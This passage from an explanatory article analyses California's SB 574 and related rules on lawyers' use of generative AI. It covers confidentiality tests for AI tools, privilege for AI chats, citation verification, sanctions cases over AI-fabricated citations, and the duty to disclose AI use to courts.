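The Legislature removed a clause on training, more likely because it thought the new access test covered the main danger of training than because it chose to allow training. It replaced the whole definition with a different test, and the committee described its additional changes as clarifying and conforming. The new test is also stricter in one respect. Under the old definition, a lawyer could authorize training, perhaps just by accepting a company's terms. Authorization is no longer enough, because everyone with access must also owe a duty of confidentiality.

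Some summaries still describe an earlier version of the bill. Farella Braun + Martel's *California's SB 574* (2026) correctly noted in May that the bill covered only "public" tools. The firm's update after the final vote repeated the word "public", although the Legislature had removed it. A lawyer relying on the update might assume that any private tool is safe.

### One client memo in three tools

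Suppose a lawyer wants AI to summarize a client's memo about a dispute with a former business partner, and the memo includes bank balances and mentions a medical condition. Whether the lawyer may do this depends on the current contract with the AI company, because terms differ between companies and change often. The lawyer has to find out who can read the memo, whether those people owe a duty of confidentiality, and whether the company will train a model on it.

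A free consumer chatbot will fail the test if its terms let the company share chats with outsiders or train a shared model on them. The State Bar's committee warns that AI products often train on what people enter and might share it with third parties. Turning off training, where the service allows it, may not be enough, because company staff might still be able to read the chats. The lawyer would then need to show that those employees were authorized and bound to keep the memo confidential.

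A business account can be acceptable if the contract forbids training on the firm's data, limits staff access and imposes a duty of confidentiality on anyone with access. A paid account does not necessarily include these terms. The lawyer also has to check who else can open the chats through the firm's own workspace, such as an outside contractor who manages the firm's computers.

A closed legal tool is the most likely to pass, but the lawyer must still check where the memo goes. A vendor may run its product on another company's model, as the maker of the Los Angeles court's AI clerk does. If the memo reaches the model's developer, the developer's staff must also meet the access test. The State Bar's committee expects lawyers to look beyond "generalized marketing assurances" to the terms of use, privacy policy or technical documentation, and to consult a security expert if necessary.

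A tool can meet the statute's requirement even if it stores the memo for a year, provided that only authorized people bound to confidentiality can open it. If anyone else can open the memo, the tool fails, even if it deletes the memo after a day. Still, longer storage gives hackers more time to steal the memo and the other side more time to demand it.

### Whether AI chats are privileged

Even if a tool passes the access test, the opposing party may still be able to demand the chats. The duty of confidentiality restricts what a lawyer may reveal. Attorney-client privilege is a separate rule of evidence that lets a client refuse to disclose confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice. The related work-product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation. WilmerHale notes that SB 574 does not settle how privilege or the work-product doctrine applies to AI-generated material.

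Under § 6173, as amended by the bill, people who give the State Bar records for a complaint about a mediator do not waive any privilege by doing so. Section 6068.1 has no similar protection for information that a lawyer enters into a compliant AI system.

The best-known ruling, in the New York federal prosecution *United States v. Heppner*, denied privilege. The defendant, the target of a securities-fraud investigation, had used Anthropic's Claude to prepare 31 documents analyzing his legal exposure. His lawyers had not told him to do this, according to the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*.

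Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that neither protection applied. According to O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026), attorney-client privilege failed mainly because Heppner's exchanges with the consumer version of Claude were not confidential, and work-product protection failed mainly because he had not acted at his lawyers' direction. Sharing the documents with his lawyers afterward could not make them privileged. Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* cites a footnote in the opinion saying that Heppner would have waived any privilege in information from his lawyers by using Claude.

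A week before Judge Rakoff's written opinion, another federal court had reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner AI Privilege 2026* (2026) attributes the difference to the *Warner* party having no lawyer and expecting litigation, and to the court treating AI as a tool rather than a person.

The difference arises partly because someone preparing their own case has no lawyer to direct the work. But the courts also seem to disagree about whether typing something into an AI system discloses it to anyone. If the software is a tool like a word processor, the user has disclosed nothing, but if the company behind it can read, keep or share the text, the user has arguably disclosed it to an outsider. The company's terms therefore matter for privilege as well as for SB 574's access test.

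Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) argues that using AI does not automatically waive privilege, because Judge Rakoff applied ordinary principles that do not depend on the technology. On that view, a California lawyer who summarizes a client's memo with a properly restricted tool has a much stronger claim to privilege than Heppner did, because the lawyer is doing the work and the AI company has promised confidentiality. *Heppner* did not decide such a case, and neither ruling binds California's state courts.

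Clients may be the greater risk, since SB 574 does not regulate what they do. Even if a lawyer writes advice with a compliant tool, the client can paste it into a free chatbot. If a California court followed the footnote in *Heppner*, the client could lose the privilege in that advice.

### The proposed amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct

The Supreme Court's 2025 letter also directed the State Bar to consider adding its AI guidance to the comments on the Rules of Professional Conduct. In response, the State Bar's committee proposed changes to six rules, revised them on June 12, 2026 after public comments, and took further comments until August 6. The Board of Trustees must consider the amendments, and the Supreme Court must adopt them before they take effect (State Bar of California, *Board Recommends NextGen Uniform Bar Exam*, 2026). Neither body appears to have acted by early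 December 2026, so SB 574 will probably take effect first.

The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the changes:

- **Competence (rule 1.1):** lawyers must exercise professional judgment over all aspects of their AI use, and must verify legal authorities they cite to clients or other parties.
- **Communication (rule 1.4):** throughout a case, lawyers must evaluate what to tell the client about AI, given its novelty and risks, the scope of the work and the client's sophistication.
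- **Confidentiality (rule 1.6):** "revealing" client information includes exposing it to an AI tool in a way that creates a substantial risk of improper access, retention or use.
- **Candor (rule 3.3):** lawyers must check that no authority they cite to a court is fabricated, misstated or taken out of context.
- **Management (rule 5.1):** managing lawyers must make reasonable efforts to establish policies on AI.
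- **Nonlawyer staff (rule 5.3):** lawyers must instruct and supervise assistants on the ethical use of technology, including AI.

These changes are all to comments, which help interpret the rules but are not themselves a basis for discipline. They apply to AI in general, while SB 574 covers only generative AI.

The first draft of the comment on competence, published by the State Bar of California (2026), required a lawyer to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used in representing a client. In the review of 10,000 contracts, lawyers might have had to check the software's decision on every contract it did not flag. The June version, in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amended Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026), requires judgment about inputs as well as outputs but no longer requires independent review of every output, which gives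 lawyers more room to check only a sample.

The June revisions also raised the threshold for confidentiality violations, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026). The resulting standard differs from SB 574's.

| Text | When a lawyer may not enter client information | Training on it | Client consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 574, June 22 version | Unauthorized people can access it | Barred unless the lawyer authorizes it | No exception |
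| SB 574 as enacted | Access extends beyond the lawyer and authorized people bound to confidentiality | Not mentioned, but barred if it gives others access | No exception |
| 2026 Practical Guidance | The tool may present material risks to confidentiality or security | One of the risks | Informed consent permits it |
| Proposed comment to rule 1.6 | Use creates a substantial risk of improper access, retention or use | One factor in judging the risk | Informed consent permits it |

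Lawyers will have to meet SB 574's access test even where rule 1.6 is more lenient. Suppose an AI company's technicians can open chats in rare emergencies but have no duty to keep them confidential. The risk to the client may be too small to count as substantial under rule 1.6, but the tool still fails the access test.

The proposals barely address AI agents. Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, whose author works for the legal services vendor Steno, objects that the first draft never used the term, although the Supreme Court had raised the subject. The court had directed the State Bar only to consider adding guidance on agents to the comments, and the State Bar put it in the Practical Guidance instead. As a result, California's most specific limits on AI agents in legal work are in an advisory document.

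## From January 2027: checking citations, and the penalties for failing to

A lawyer who has chosen a sufficiently private AI tool still has to check its output. SB 574 contains two duties to check, which are in different codes and have different enforcers.

Section 6068.1(a)(3)(B) requires lawyers who use generative AI to take reasonable steps to verify its output, including all case and statutory citations, and to correct errors in any material they use. The duty covers facts and summaries as well as law. If an AI tool gets the notice period in a lease wrong and the lawyer repeats the mistake in an email to the client, the lawyer may have breached the duty. The State Bar enforces it.

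Under § 128.7(b)(2), a lawyer who copies a citation from an old brief into a new court paper must personally verify it, even if nobody used AI for either document. The court enforces this rule with sanctions.

The duties also differ in strictness. A lawyer who takes reasonable steps and still misses an error in AI output has complied with § 6068.1. Benesch points out that SB 574 does not define "reasonable steps" or require a specific procedure. Mondaq suggests that they may include confirming that an authority exists, remains good law and supports the point. Section 128.7, by contrast, makes no allowance for reasonable effort. Read literally, it forbids a citation that no responsible lawyer has verified, even if the citation is accurate. But an accurate citation that nobody verified is likely to go unnoticed, so judges will mostly apply the rule when a false citation shows that nobody checked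 it.

The citation rule covers "any citations", so it may also apply to references to evidence and transcripts. Checking only the case law would not have caught the problem in the California Court of Appeal's *Shayan v. Shakib* (2025), where a brief quoted the trial judge from a hearing in a different case, with ellipses in place of the words that would have revealed this.

### What "personally verified" requires

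Checking a citation can mean confirming that the case exists, that it contains the quotation, or that it supports the argument. The Legislature deleted the words "read and" from the citation rule in August, so it is unclear which of these checks the rule requires.

Searching for the case is probably not enough to verify a citation, because a citation is wrong if the source does not support the point it is cited for. The deletion more plausibly affects how much of a decision the lawyer must read. A lawyer who cites a 60-page opinion for a familiar standard might verify the citation by reading the relevant pages, though this is risky because the passage could come from a dissent or describe an argument that the court went on to reject.

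Other law still requires lawyers to read what they cite. *Noland* called this a fundamental duty. In a 2026 disciplinary order, *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court that covers California) told lawyers to "read everything cited in a court filing". Both courts based the duty on existing rules, and § 6068.1 preserves the duty of competence. A lawyer who verifies citations without reading the cases might therefore comply with § 128.7 and still face discipline.

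Reading the cases carefully also does not excuse an inaccurate brief. The lawyer in *Shayan* declared that he had read every cited opinion in full. He blamed his drafting process, in which he wrote placeholder paraphrases and told his staff to replace them with real quotations or delete them. The California Court of Appeal held him responsible whether or not he had read the cases, because the finished brief misrepresented them. FBT Gibbons' *California Appellate Courts Remind Practioners to Avoid Citing AI Hallucinations* describes the courts' approach as strict liability.

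*Shayan* also shows why the lawyer has to check the final version. *Calif. Atty Apologizes, Blames OpenCase For False Citations* (Perez, 2026) reports on a lawyer who said that false citations appeared in a later draft after a citation check with an AI product. If that account is true, the check introduced the errors.

In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court adopted a different test, amending its rules so that anyone who signs a court filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". A Florida judge can look up whether a citation exists, but a judge applying California's new rule has to decide what the lawyer did before filing, which is harder to prove.

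### Whether a colleague can do the checking

Section 128.7 requires the attorney responsible for submitting a paper to verify its citations, so a paralegal's check is not enough by itself. According to Mondaq, lawyers may still delegate research, but the responsible attorney cannot rely solely on someone else's check. Also according to Mondaq, the statute does not settle who is responsible when several lawyers sign or appear on a paper.

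The Legislature's change from "the attorney" to "an attorney" suggests that only one responsible attorney needs to verify the citations. If a partner and an associate both sign a brief, the associate could presumably verify them all. Read very literally, the rule could instead require both to do so, because the partner is also "an attorney responsible". But that reading would make ten lawyers on a large case repeat the same check, which the Legislature is unlikely to have wanted, since the same amendment loosened the rule.

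The harder case is when an associate who isn't named on the filing checks the citations and only the partner signs. Daily Journal's *Another attorney sanctioned for failing to check AI-generated work* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the state Court of Appeal described a lawyer's duty to personally verify authorities as nondelegable. It is safest for the person who checks the citations to sign the filing too. Benesch recommends designating an attorney to verify the citations in each filing and keeping records of how the team used AI.

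### How a court imposes sanctions

Under § 128.7(c)(1), an opponent who finds a false citation and wants sanctions must prepare a separate motion that describes the specific misconduct, and serve it on the lawyer without filing it. The lawyer then has 21 days, or another period that the court sets, to withdraw or correct the paper. If the lawyer does so within this period, known as the safe harbor, the opponent may not file the motion.

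A judge who finds the problem first can issue an order to show cause, which describes the apparent violation and directs the lawyer to explain why it is not a violation. The lawyer again has 21 days to correct the paper. The California Court of Appeal (2013) held that this period runs from service of the order, so the lawyer gets the full 21 days even after making earlier corrections.

Any sanction must be limited to what is enough to deter the lawyer from repeating the violation, or others in a similar position from doing the same. The court can issue nonmonetary directives or order a penalty paid into court. If a party moved for sanctions, the court can also make the lawyer pay that party's reasonable attorney's fees and expenses resulting directly from the violation. Unless there are exceptional circumstances, the law firm is jointly responsible for violations by its partners, associates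 and employees.

The court must also consider whether the party seeking sanctions "exercised due diligence". This could count against an opponent who, as in *Noland*, missed the fake citations. If the parties settle before the judge issues an order to show cause, the judge can no longer impose a monetary sanction on the court's own initiative.

Suppose a lawyer files a motion for summary judgment on Monday, February 1, 2027, with a hearing set for May, and one of the cases it cites does not exist.

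- **February 8:** The opposing lawyer searches for the case, finds nothing, and serves a sanctions motion by hand without filing it.
- **March 1:** The 21 days end. If the first lawyer has filed a corrected motion by now, the opponent cannot seek sanctions under § 128.7.
- **March 2:** If the lawyer has done nothing, the opponent may file the sanctions motion.
- **April:** The judge finds a violation and orders the lawyer and the firm to pay $4,000, for eight hours of the opposing lawyer's time at $500 an hour.

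If the judge had noticed the fake case first and served an order to show cause on March 15, the lawyer would have had until April 5 to correct it. Any monetary penalty would then have gone to the court.

Judges enforce these steps strictly. In the San Diego Superior Court's *Tovar vs American Automatic Fire Suppression Inc* (2025), the defendants admitted to submitting authority that was miscited, irrelevant or nonexistent. Judge Carolyn Caietti was "deeply troubled" but imposed no sanctions, because the plaintiff had not met the requirement to serve a separate motion and wait 21 days. The court's own order did not describe the misconduct specifically enough, and the file did not show when the defendants had received that order. SB 574 leaves all these requirements in place, so the same mistakes would defeat a motion under the new citation rule.

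A lawyer who does not raise the safe harbor in the trial court can lose its protection. In *Quinteros v. Harbor Distributing*, a San Francisco judge sanctioned a law firm over a brief with fabricated quotations. The firm argued on appeal that it had been denied the safe harbor. *Sanctions*, a post on a blog about California attorney's fees, explains that the Court of Appeal rejected this argument because the firm had not made it in the trial court. The firm could also have withdrawn its brief before the sanctions hearing.

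The same failure to object may have cost the firm $5,000. The judge had raised the matter with an order to show cause, but made the firm pay the money to the opposing party. Section 128.7(d) allows payment to an opponent only when the sanction is "imposed on motion" and the opponent made the motion. On its face, the section allowed the judge to order only a penalty payable to the court.

The 21-day period also works better for some papers than others. A motion filed months before its hearing leaves plenty of time for a correction, but a judge may rule on a short opposition brief before the period ends. A correction that late does little for the opponent, who has already spent time looking for the fake case.

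A correction must also be honest. In *Tovar*, defense counsel filed a notice that called false citations "clerical errors". The Ninth Circuit instead expects a lawyer who discovers a hallucination to tell the court and the other side immediately, describe the kind of error and disclose how it happened. In the example, a lawyer who quietly replaces the fake case on February 22 may avoid sanctions under § 128.7 but still violate the duty of candor.

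### Papers and people the citation rule misses

The new rule does not apply to discovery, the stage at which the parties demand evidence from each other. It refers to "any other paper filed in any court", but it is part of § 128.7, and subdivision (g) of that section excludes "disclosures and discovery requests, responses, objections, and motions". The exclusion covers a motion asking a judge to order the other side to hand over documents, even though such a motion can contain as many case citations as any other.

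One of the false citations in *Tovar* was in a discovery motion, which sought to compel the plaintiff to undergo a medical examination. Judge Caietti denied sanctions because of the safe harbor and did not discuss subdivision (g), which would have been another obstacle to sanctions. Section 6068.1 still requires a lawyer who uses AI for a discovery motion to take reasonable steps to check the output. That duty does not cover a lawyer who copies a false citation from an old brief, though the rules on competence and candor still apply.

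The citation rule also leaves out people who represent themselves, but courts can sanction them under other law. In August 2026, the Court of Appeal ordered a married couple to pay the other side's attorney's fees. The couple had relied on nonexistent authorities and fabricated quotations in their own appeal, according to California Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026).

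A third problem looks like a drafting mistake. Section 128.7(d)(1) has long protected clients from fines for their lawyers' bad legal arguments by barring monetary sanctions against a represented party "for a violation of paragraph (2) of subdivision (b)". SB 574 put different text in paragraph (2) but left the reference in (d)(1) unchanged.

| Subject | Old position | New position |
|---|---|---|
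| Paper has no improper purpose | (b)(1) | (b)(1)(A) |
| Legal arguments have a basis in law | (b)(2) | (b)(1)(B) |
| Factual claims have evidence | (b)(3) | (b)(1)(C) |
| Denials have evidence | (b)(4) | (b)(1)(D) |
| Citations are personally verified | None | (b)(2) |
| Monetary sanctions barred against represented clients | For unfounded legal arguments | For unverified citations |

*Shayan* confirms the old numbering, because in December 2025 the court quoted § 128.7(b)(2) as the requirement that legal contentions be "warranted by existing law" or by a nonfrivolous argument for changing it.

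Under the new text, a judge could fine a client for a frivolous legal theory that only the lawyer could assess. A footnote on Mondaq calls this result apparently unintended and says that fixing it might take a new law or a court's interpretation. Another law firm's note on Mondaq says that courts may not fine represented parties under the citation rule, but doesn't mention that these parties lost their older protection.

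The practical danger is probably small. Judges can sanction only someone who violated subdivision (b) or is responsible for the violation, and even then they don't have to. A client who left the legal theory to the lawyer has a good defense, but a sophisticated company that pressed its lawyer to make a frivolous argument would now be more exposed to sanctions. The Legislature could restore the reference in 2027, although an ordinary bill would not take effect until January 2028.

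### What courts already did to lawyers

California's courts were punishing false citations well before SB 574. The most severe recent order involving California lawyers came from the Ninth Circuit on June 3, 2026, in *Malkeet Lnu v. Blanche*. Mike Singh Sethi and William Rounds, of an immigration firm in Orange County, represented a family seeking asylum. Law graduates who were not yet licensed wrote the firm's legal arguments and found the cases to support them. Sethi signed the briefs, and he and Rounds later admitted they did not normally check the graduates' citations.

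The opening brief cited two nonexistent cases, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder". Rounds found the errors while preparing for oral argument, and Sethi asked to correct them as typographical errors, replacing them with two real cases with similar names, *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. Neither supported the brief's points. At the argument, Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded that someone might have. In their written response, the two lawyers accepted that someone probably had.

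The court did not punish them for using AI. It reasoned that a lawyer breaks the rules "at the point of signing and filing", so it generally does not matter whether a false citation came from software or a person. Leaving the checking to subordinates did not excuse Sethi, nor did his firm's policy against AI.

The court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practicing before it for six months. They also had to send the order to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case. For two years, all of the firm's lawyers must state in each filing, under penalty of perjury, whether they used AI and, if so, which tool. The court said an honest admission at the start might have led to a lighter sanction.

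The court had granted the family's petition in November 2025, despite the fabricated citations in the family's briefs. In their own brief, the government's lawyers had not pointed out the fabrications.

Denials are common in the state cases too. In *Schlichter v. Kennedy*, a lawyer declared under penalty of perjury that the allegation about AI hallucinations was "entirely untrue". At a hearing before the California Court of Appeal, he admitted using AI to regenerate his brief and suggested several other possible causes of the errors, including his eyesight.

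By contrast, the lawyer in the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Alvarez* admitted that he had not verified the cases AI gave him. The court found this particularly disturbing because he represented a criminal defendant, but he apologized, withdrew from the case and received one of the smallest fines. *Appeal Sanctions*, another post on the attorney's fees blog, attributes a larger fine in *Domestic Partnership of Campos & Munoz* to the lawyer's failure to be forthcoming.

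*Quinteros* is the closest precedent for the new citation rule because the trial judge used § 128.7 itself. The law firm had brought overlapping wage class actions in Los Angeles and San Francisco, and a contract attorney wrote its opposition to pausing the San Francisco case. The judge found at least eight fabricated quotations in it, most or all of them attributed to real cases. He considered such quotations more insidious than invented cases (*Quinteros v. Harbor Dist. Co*, 2026). The firm also argued that the punishment did not fit the crime, but the Court of Appeal found this objection meritless, according to Oncidi (2026) in *Quinteros v. Harbor Distrib., LLC, 2026 WL 1693424 (Cal. Ct. App. 2026)*.

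| Decision | Sanction | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. Alvarez*, October 2025 | $1,500 | Lawyer admitted relying on AI without checking |
| *Shayan v. Shakib*, December 2025 | $7,500; brief struck, with 10 days to correct it | Lawyer denied using AI and called the errors clerical |
| *Campos & Munoz*, March 2026 | $5,000 | Lawyer was not forthcoming |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, June 2026 | $2,500 each; six-month suspension | Lawyers called the errors typographical and denied using AI |
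| *Quinteros v. Harbor*, June 2026 | $5,000 to the opponent, $1,000 to the court | Firm did not check a contract attorney's work |
| Carlton Floyd's appeal, July 2026 | $1,500 | Lawyer's AI-assisted brief had fabricated quotations |

These decisions will remain useful after January. In September 2026 the state Supreme Court refused to review *Quinteros* or remove it from the published reports, according to California Courts Newsroom's *Calif. Supreme Court Lets Stand Attorney Sanctions for AI Hallucinations* (2026). Trial judges can therefore rely on it when a firm blames someone it hired.

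The State Bar has also started to act. Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse* identifies the lawyer suspended in April 2026 as Sepideh Ardestani. She had filed a motion with citation errors but denied that AI caused them. Her one-year suspension was stayed after 30 days, so she would lose about a month of practice unless the stay was lifted. According to California Courts Newsroom's *Two Attorneys Face Disciplinary Charges, Third Agrees to License Suspension* (2026), prosecutors had charged two other lawyers and were pursuing two more. One notice of charges from the State Bar of California concerns an opposition filed in an Orange County injury case in October 2025, a month after the warning to the profession in *Noland*.

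### Whether a statute adds deterrence

WilmerHale concludes that SB 574 "puts teeth" behind familiar duties and may indicate an appetite for more aggressive sanctions. There is little evidence for this in § 128.7. SB 574 does not raise any fine, shorten the safe harbor or remove the deterrence limit, and the trial judge in *Quinteros* applied the old text to fabricated quotations without difficulty.

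The lawyers in these cases already had reasons to check their citations. The lawyer in *Alvarez* had taken courses on AI and knew that it could invent cases, but he felt rushed and verified nothing. The fines are modest. A lawyer who charges $500 an hour earns $1,500 in three hours, and most of the US cases counted for 2025 ended without a fine.

Publicity and discipline are probably stronger deterrents than fines. The State Bar Act requires courts to report most sanctions of $1,000 or more to the State Bar, so even the smallest fine in the table can lead to an investigation. SB 574 may make that investigation riskier for the lawyer. California's competence rule forbids incompetent work only if it is intentional, reckless, grossly negligent or repeated, so one careless mistake may not violate it. Section 6068.1 has no such threshold, so on its face a single failure to take reasonable steps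 is a violation, although the State Bar Court might be reluctant to discipline a lawyer for one ordinary mistake.

The citation rule could also matter more for firms than for individual lawyers. A partner who signs briefs without checking them, as Sethi did, might have believed that a policy against AI and instructions to staff were enough. The court in *Lnu* rejected that belief in June, and from January a California statute will require a responsible attorney to verify every citation. That rule is specific enough for firms to make it a step in their filing procedure, and they have a reason to do so because they share responsibility for violations. If SB 574 reduces false citations, it will probably be because firms add this step, though the law's effect will be hard to separate from that of better AI tools.

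### Federal courts and visiting lawyers

The citation rule probably does not apply in federal courts, even though its text covers papers filed in "any court". Section 128.7 is part of California's Code of Civil Procedure, while federal trial courts sanction improper filings under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Rule 11 also gives lawyers 21 days to correct a paper when an opponent seeks sanctions, but not when the judge initiates them. A lawyer who cites a fake case may therefore have less protection in federal court than in state court.

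The duty to check AI output is more likely to apply to California lawyers in federal court, because § 6068.1 is part of the State Bar Act. In *Lnu*, the Ninth Circuit treated that Act and California's Rules of Professional Conduct as the applicable standards because the two lawyers had their main office in California. By the same reasoning, it could apply § 6068.1 from January. Federal trial courts in California have also generally adopted the state's professional standards through their local rules. The Ninth Circuit already treats a lawyer's signature as an attestation that the lawyer has reviewed the filing and its authorities.

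The rules for visiting lawyers depend on the court. In California's state courts, § 128.7 applies to anyone who presents a paper, and rule 9.40(f) also subjects lawyers admitted for a single case to § 6068.1. That rule does not govern admission to federal courts, where each court decides which professional standards visiting lawyers must follow. Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, a lawyer with a main office in New York might have to follow New York's rules instead of California's. Benesch advises companies to have their out-of-state and local lawyers follow the same procedure for meeting SB 574's duties, including in California's federal courts.

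## From January 2027: telling the court that AI was used

A lawyer who uses generative AI to help prepare a brief must disclose this to the court, even if they have checked every citation. Section 6068.1(a)(3)(C) requires lawyers who use the technology in their practice to disclose that use "to the court for all documents submitted to ...". For content they provide to the public, they only have to consider disclosing it.

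The duty on public content is as weak as the item in Standard 10.80 that it copies, because it would be hard to prove that a lawyer never thought about labeling an AI-written blog post. Contracts and advice letters normally go only to clients and other parties, so neither duty covers them.

The duty to the court is much stricter. It has no exception for minor uses, and it requires more than the "reasonable steps" that satisfy the duty to check AI output. Senator Umberg told an Assembly committee in July 2026 that the bill "just adds transparency to the use of artificial intelligence", according to a transcript quoted in ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide whether to put personal citation verification*. How much transparency the bill adds depends on what counts as using AI.

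### What counts as use

SB 574 defines generative AI but not "use", so it is unclear whether some limited uses count. Benesch's examples are editing a brief that a person has already written, using AI-assisted research tools, and summarizing a deposition with AI before writing the brief without it.

On a narrow reading, lawyers must disclose AI use only if AI produced some of the document's content. The duty is tied to documents, which gives this reading some support. California Courts Newsroom's *Use AI?* (2026) also described the bill as covering AI that lawyers use "to produce" court documents, but a news summary has no legal force.

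On a broad reading, any use of AI that contributed to the document counts, even if none of the AI's words appear in it. The statute's wording supports this reading, because the duty on public content applies only when AI "is used to create content", while the duty to the court, in the same sentence, has no such limit. Courts often treat such a difference as deliberate, but this one may be accidental, because the Legislature took the clause on public content from Standard 10.80 in January and added the duty to the court six months later.

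The definition of generative AI extends the broad reading further. The Assembly Appropriations Committee warned in its August 5 analysis, reproduced by CalMatters, that the definition "likely reaches" AI features embedded in legal research platforms. According to the State Bar of California's *Generative AI Practical Guidance*, many research, document review and practice management tools contain some AI even when not labeled as AI. Not all of that AI is generative, but a lawyer may not know which parts are. Suppose a lawyer searches the web for a filing deadline, reads the AI summary above the results, and then confirms the date in the court rules. On the broad reading, the lawyer arguably has to disclose AI use in the motion filed by that deadline.

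One way to avoid this kind of result is to treat each AI feature, rather than the whole product, as the "system" that the lawyer uses. A lawyer who retrieves a known case from a research platform without using its chatbot would then have nothing to disclose. This reading seems sensible and fits the committee's warning, which was about "features", but the text does not require it.

### One motion, four steps

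Suppose a lawyer finds cases with an AI search tool, asks a chatbot for an outline, writes the motion without AI, and then runs it through an AI editor. Which of these steps does the lawyer have to disclose?

The Federal Court of Canada has required a declaration about AI-generated content since December 2023 and has had to answer similar questions. Schmitz (2024), in *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure*, reports that Justice Alan Diner told lawyers to ask whether AI is doing something they would previously have done themselves or given to an associate or a student. If AI is in effect a "co-author", they must declare it. Asking generative AI for the leading cases requires a declaration even if a person then checks that the cases exist. Using a grammar checker or legal research software does not.

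| Step | SB 574, narrow reading | SB 574, broad reading | Canadian test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research with an AI search tool | No disclosure | Disclose | Declare if generative AI chose the cases; not for ordinary research software |
| Outline from a chatbot | Probably no disclosure if the lawyer wrote every sentence | Disclose | Probably declare, since an associate could have done it |
| Writing by hand | No disclosure | No disclosure | No declaration |
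| Polishing with an AI editor | Disclose if it rewrote sentences | Disclose | Not for grammar and spelling; probably declare if it rewrote passages |

The statute requires disclosure of "the use" of AI for the document, so one statement can cover all the steps. The lawyer has to disclose on either reading if the editor rewrote sentences, but only on the broad reading if the lawyer skips the editor.

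The narrow reading would therefore exempt a motion even if an AI tool found every case it cites, although AI research is an obvious source of false citations. Exempting AI editing would also be risky, because the lawyer in *Noland* said he had used ChatGPT only to "enhance" his own drafts. A cautious lawyer will follow the broad reading, since disclosure may take only one sentence.

The duty applies to a lawyer "who uses" generative AI, so if a client writes a declaration with ChatGPT and the lawyer files it unchanged, the lawyer arguably has nothing to disclose. In Canada, Justice Diner goes further, asking lawyers who take over a case to find out whether AI helped with the earlier papers, and to tell the court if they suspect it did but can't confirm it. A California lawyer whose paralegal drafts with AI has a weaker argument for not disclosing it, because the State Bar would probably treat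 work by supervised staff as the lawyer's own.

The phrase "all documents" covers more than the citation rule does. It appears to include witness declarations, proposed orders and discovery motions, which § 128.7 excludes. It does not appear to include a brief for an arbitrator, because an arbitrator is not a court. The duty seems to depend on when the lawyer submits the document, so a lawyer who drafts a motion with AI in December 2026 and files it in January should disclose the AI use.

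### What the disclosure has to contain

Benesch points out that SB 574 does not specify the wording, format or placement of the disclosure. A sentence such as "Counsel used generative artificial intelligence in preparing this motion" would seem to be enough. The text does not require the lawyer to name the tool, identify the passages it affected or attach the prompts. The lawyer must make the disclosure to the court rather than to the other side, but opponents normally receive a copy of whatever a lawyer files.

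No California state court appears to have issued a form or local rule for the new duty by early December 2026. Benesch expects practice to vary and advises lawyers to check the websites of local courts and individual judges. But local courts may have limited power to set their own requirements, because Rule 3.20 of the California Rules of Court generally bars trial courts from making local rules on motions or the format of papers. A standard form would probably have to come from the Judicial Council.

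Federal judges set their own requirements. According to *What California SB 574 Means for Attorneys Drafting Briefs with GenAI*, a post by the legal software vendor TypeLaw, a federal bankruptcy judge in California already requires lawyers to disclose AI drafting and certify that they have independently verified the content. ComplexDiscovery notes that SB 574 does not define "the court", so it is unclear whether the state duty applies to California lawyers in federal court. If it does, a lawyer before that judge would have to meet both requirements, though one carefully worded statement could probably do so.

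### How anyone would enforce it

A lawyer who fails to disclose AI use violates the State Bar Act, not § 128.7. The State Bar can therefore discipline the lawyer, but an opponent cannot use the sanctions procedure that applies to citations, and the lawyer does not get the 21 days that procedure allows for correcting the paper. A law firm wrote on Mondaq that SB 574 gives courts "a clear framework to impose sanctions for violations", which is true of the citation rule but not of the disclosure rule.

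A judge who suspects undisclosed AI use can still order the lawyer to explain how the brief was written. If the lawyer disobeys without good cause, the judge can impose a fine of up to $1,500 under § 177.5 of the Code of Civil Procedure. The judge can also refer the matter to the State Bar.

The bigger obstacle is detection, because a well-checked brief looks the same whether or not AI helped to write it. In most cases the State Bar would learn that a lawyer had failed to disclose AI use only after someone found a false citation, and the lawyer would already be in trouble for that. The disclosure duty would then mainly add another charge. Lawyers whose citations are accurate would have little reason to fear being caught if they didn't disclose.

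### Whether disclosure exposes a lawyer's work

California gives its strongest work-product protection to writings that reflect a lawyer's impressions, conclusions, opinions, or legal research or theories. A lawyer's prompts to a chatbot often reflect these. For example, a lawyer who asks a chatbot to find the weakest point in the client's argument has written down a theory of the case.

A bare statement that the lawyer used AI reveals none of this, and SB 574 does not require more. But an opponent who reads the disclosure may demand the chats, and the lawyer will have to object. The objection should usually succeed if the brief is accurate. If the brief cites a fabricated case, the judge will want to know how that happened, and the lawyer may have to describe the process in some detail to show good faith. Even then, the lawyer can often name the tool and the mistake without handing over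 the prompts.

Witness declarations are more sensitive because, if a lawyer discloses that AI helped write one, the other side will ask the witness which words are their own. That could embarrass the witness, but it is a fair question about evidence, and answering it doesn't require revealing the lawyer's prompts.

### Two declarations in about 24,000 cases

Canada's experience suggests that many lawyers will ignore a disclosure rule. The Federal Court, a national trial court that mainly hears immigration cases, issued its first notice on AI on December 20, 2023, and updated it on May 7, 2024. If AI helped to prepare a document, the updated notice, Federal Court (2024), requires a declaration in the first paragraph stating whether AI helped with all of it or only specified paragraphs. Unlike SB 574, the notice also applies to people without lawyers.

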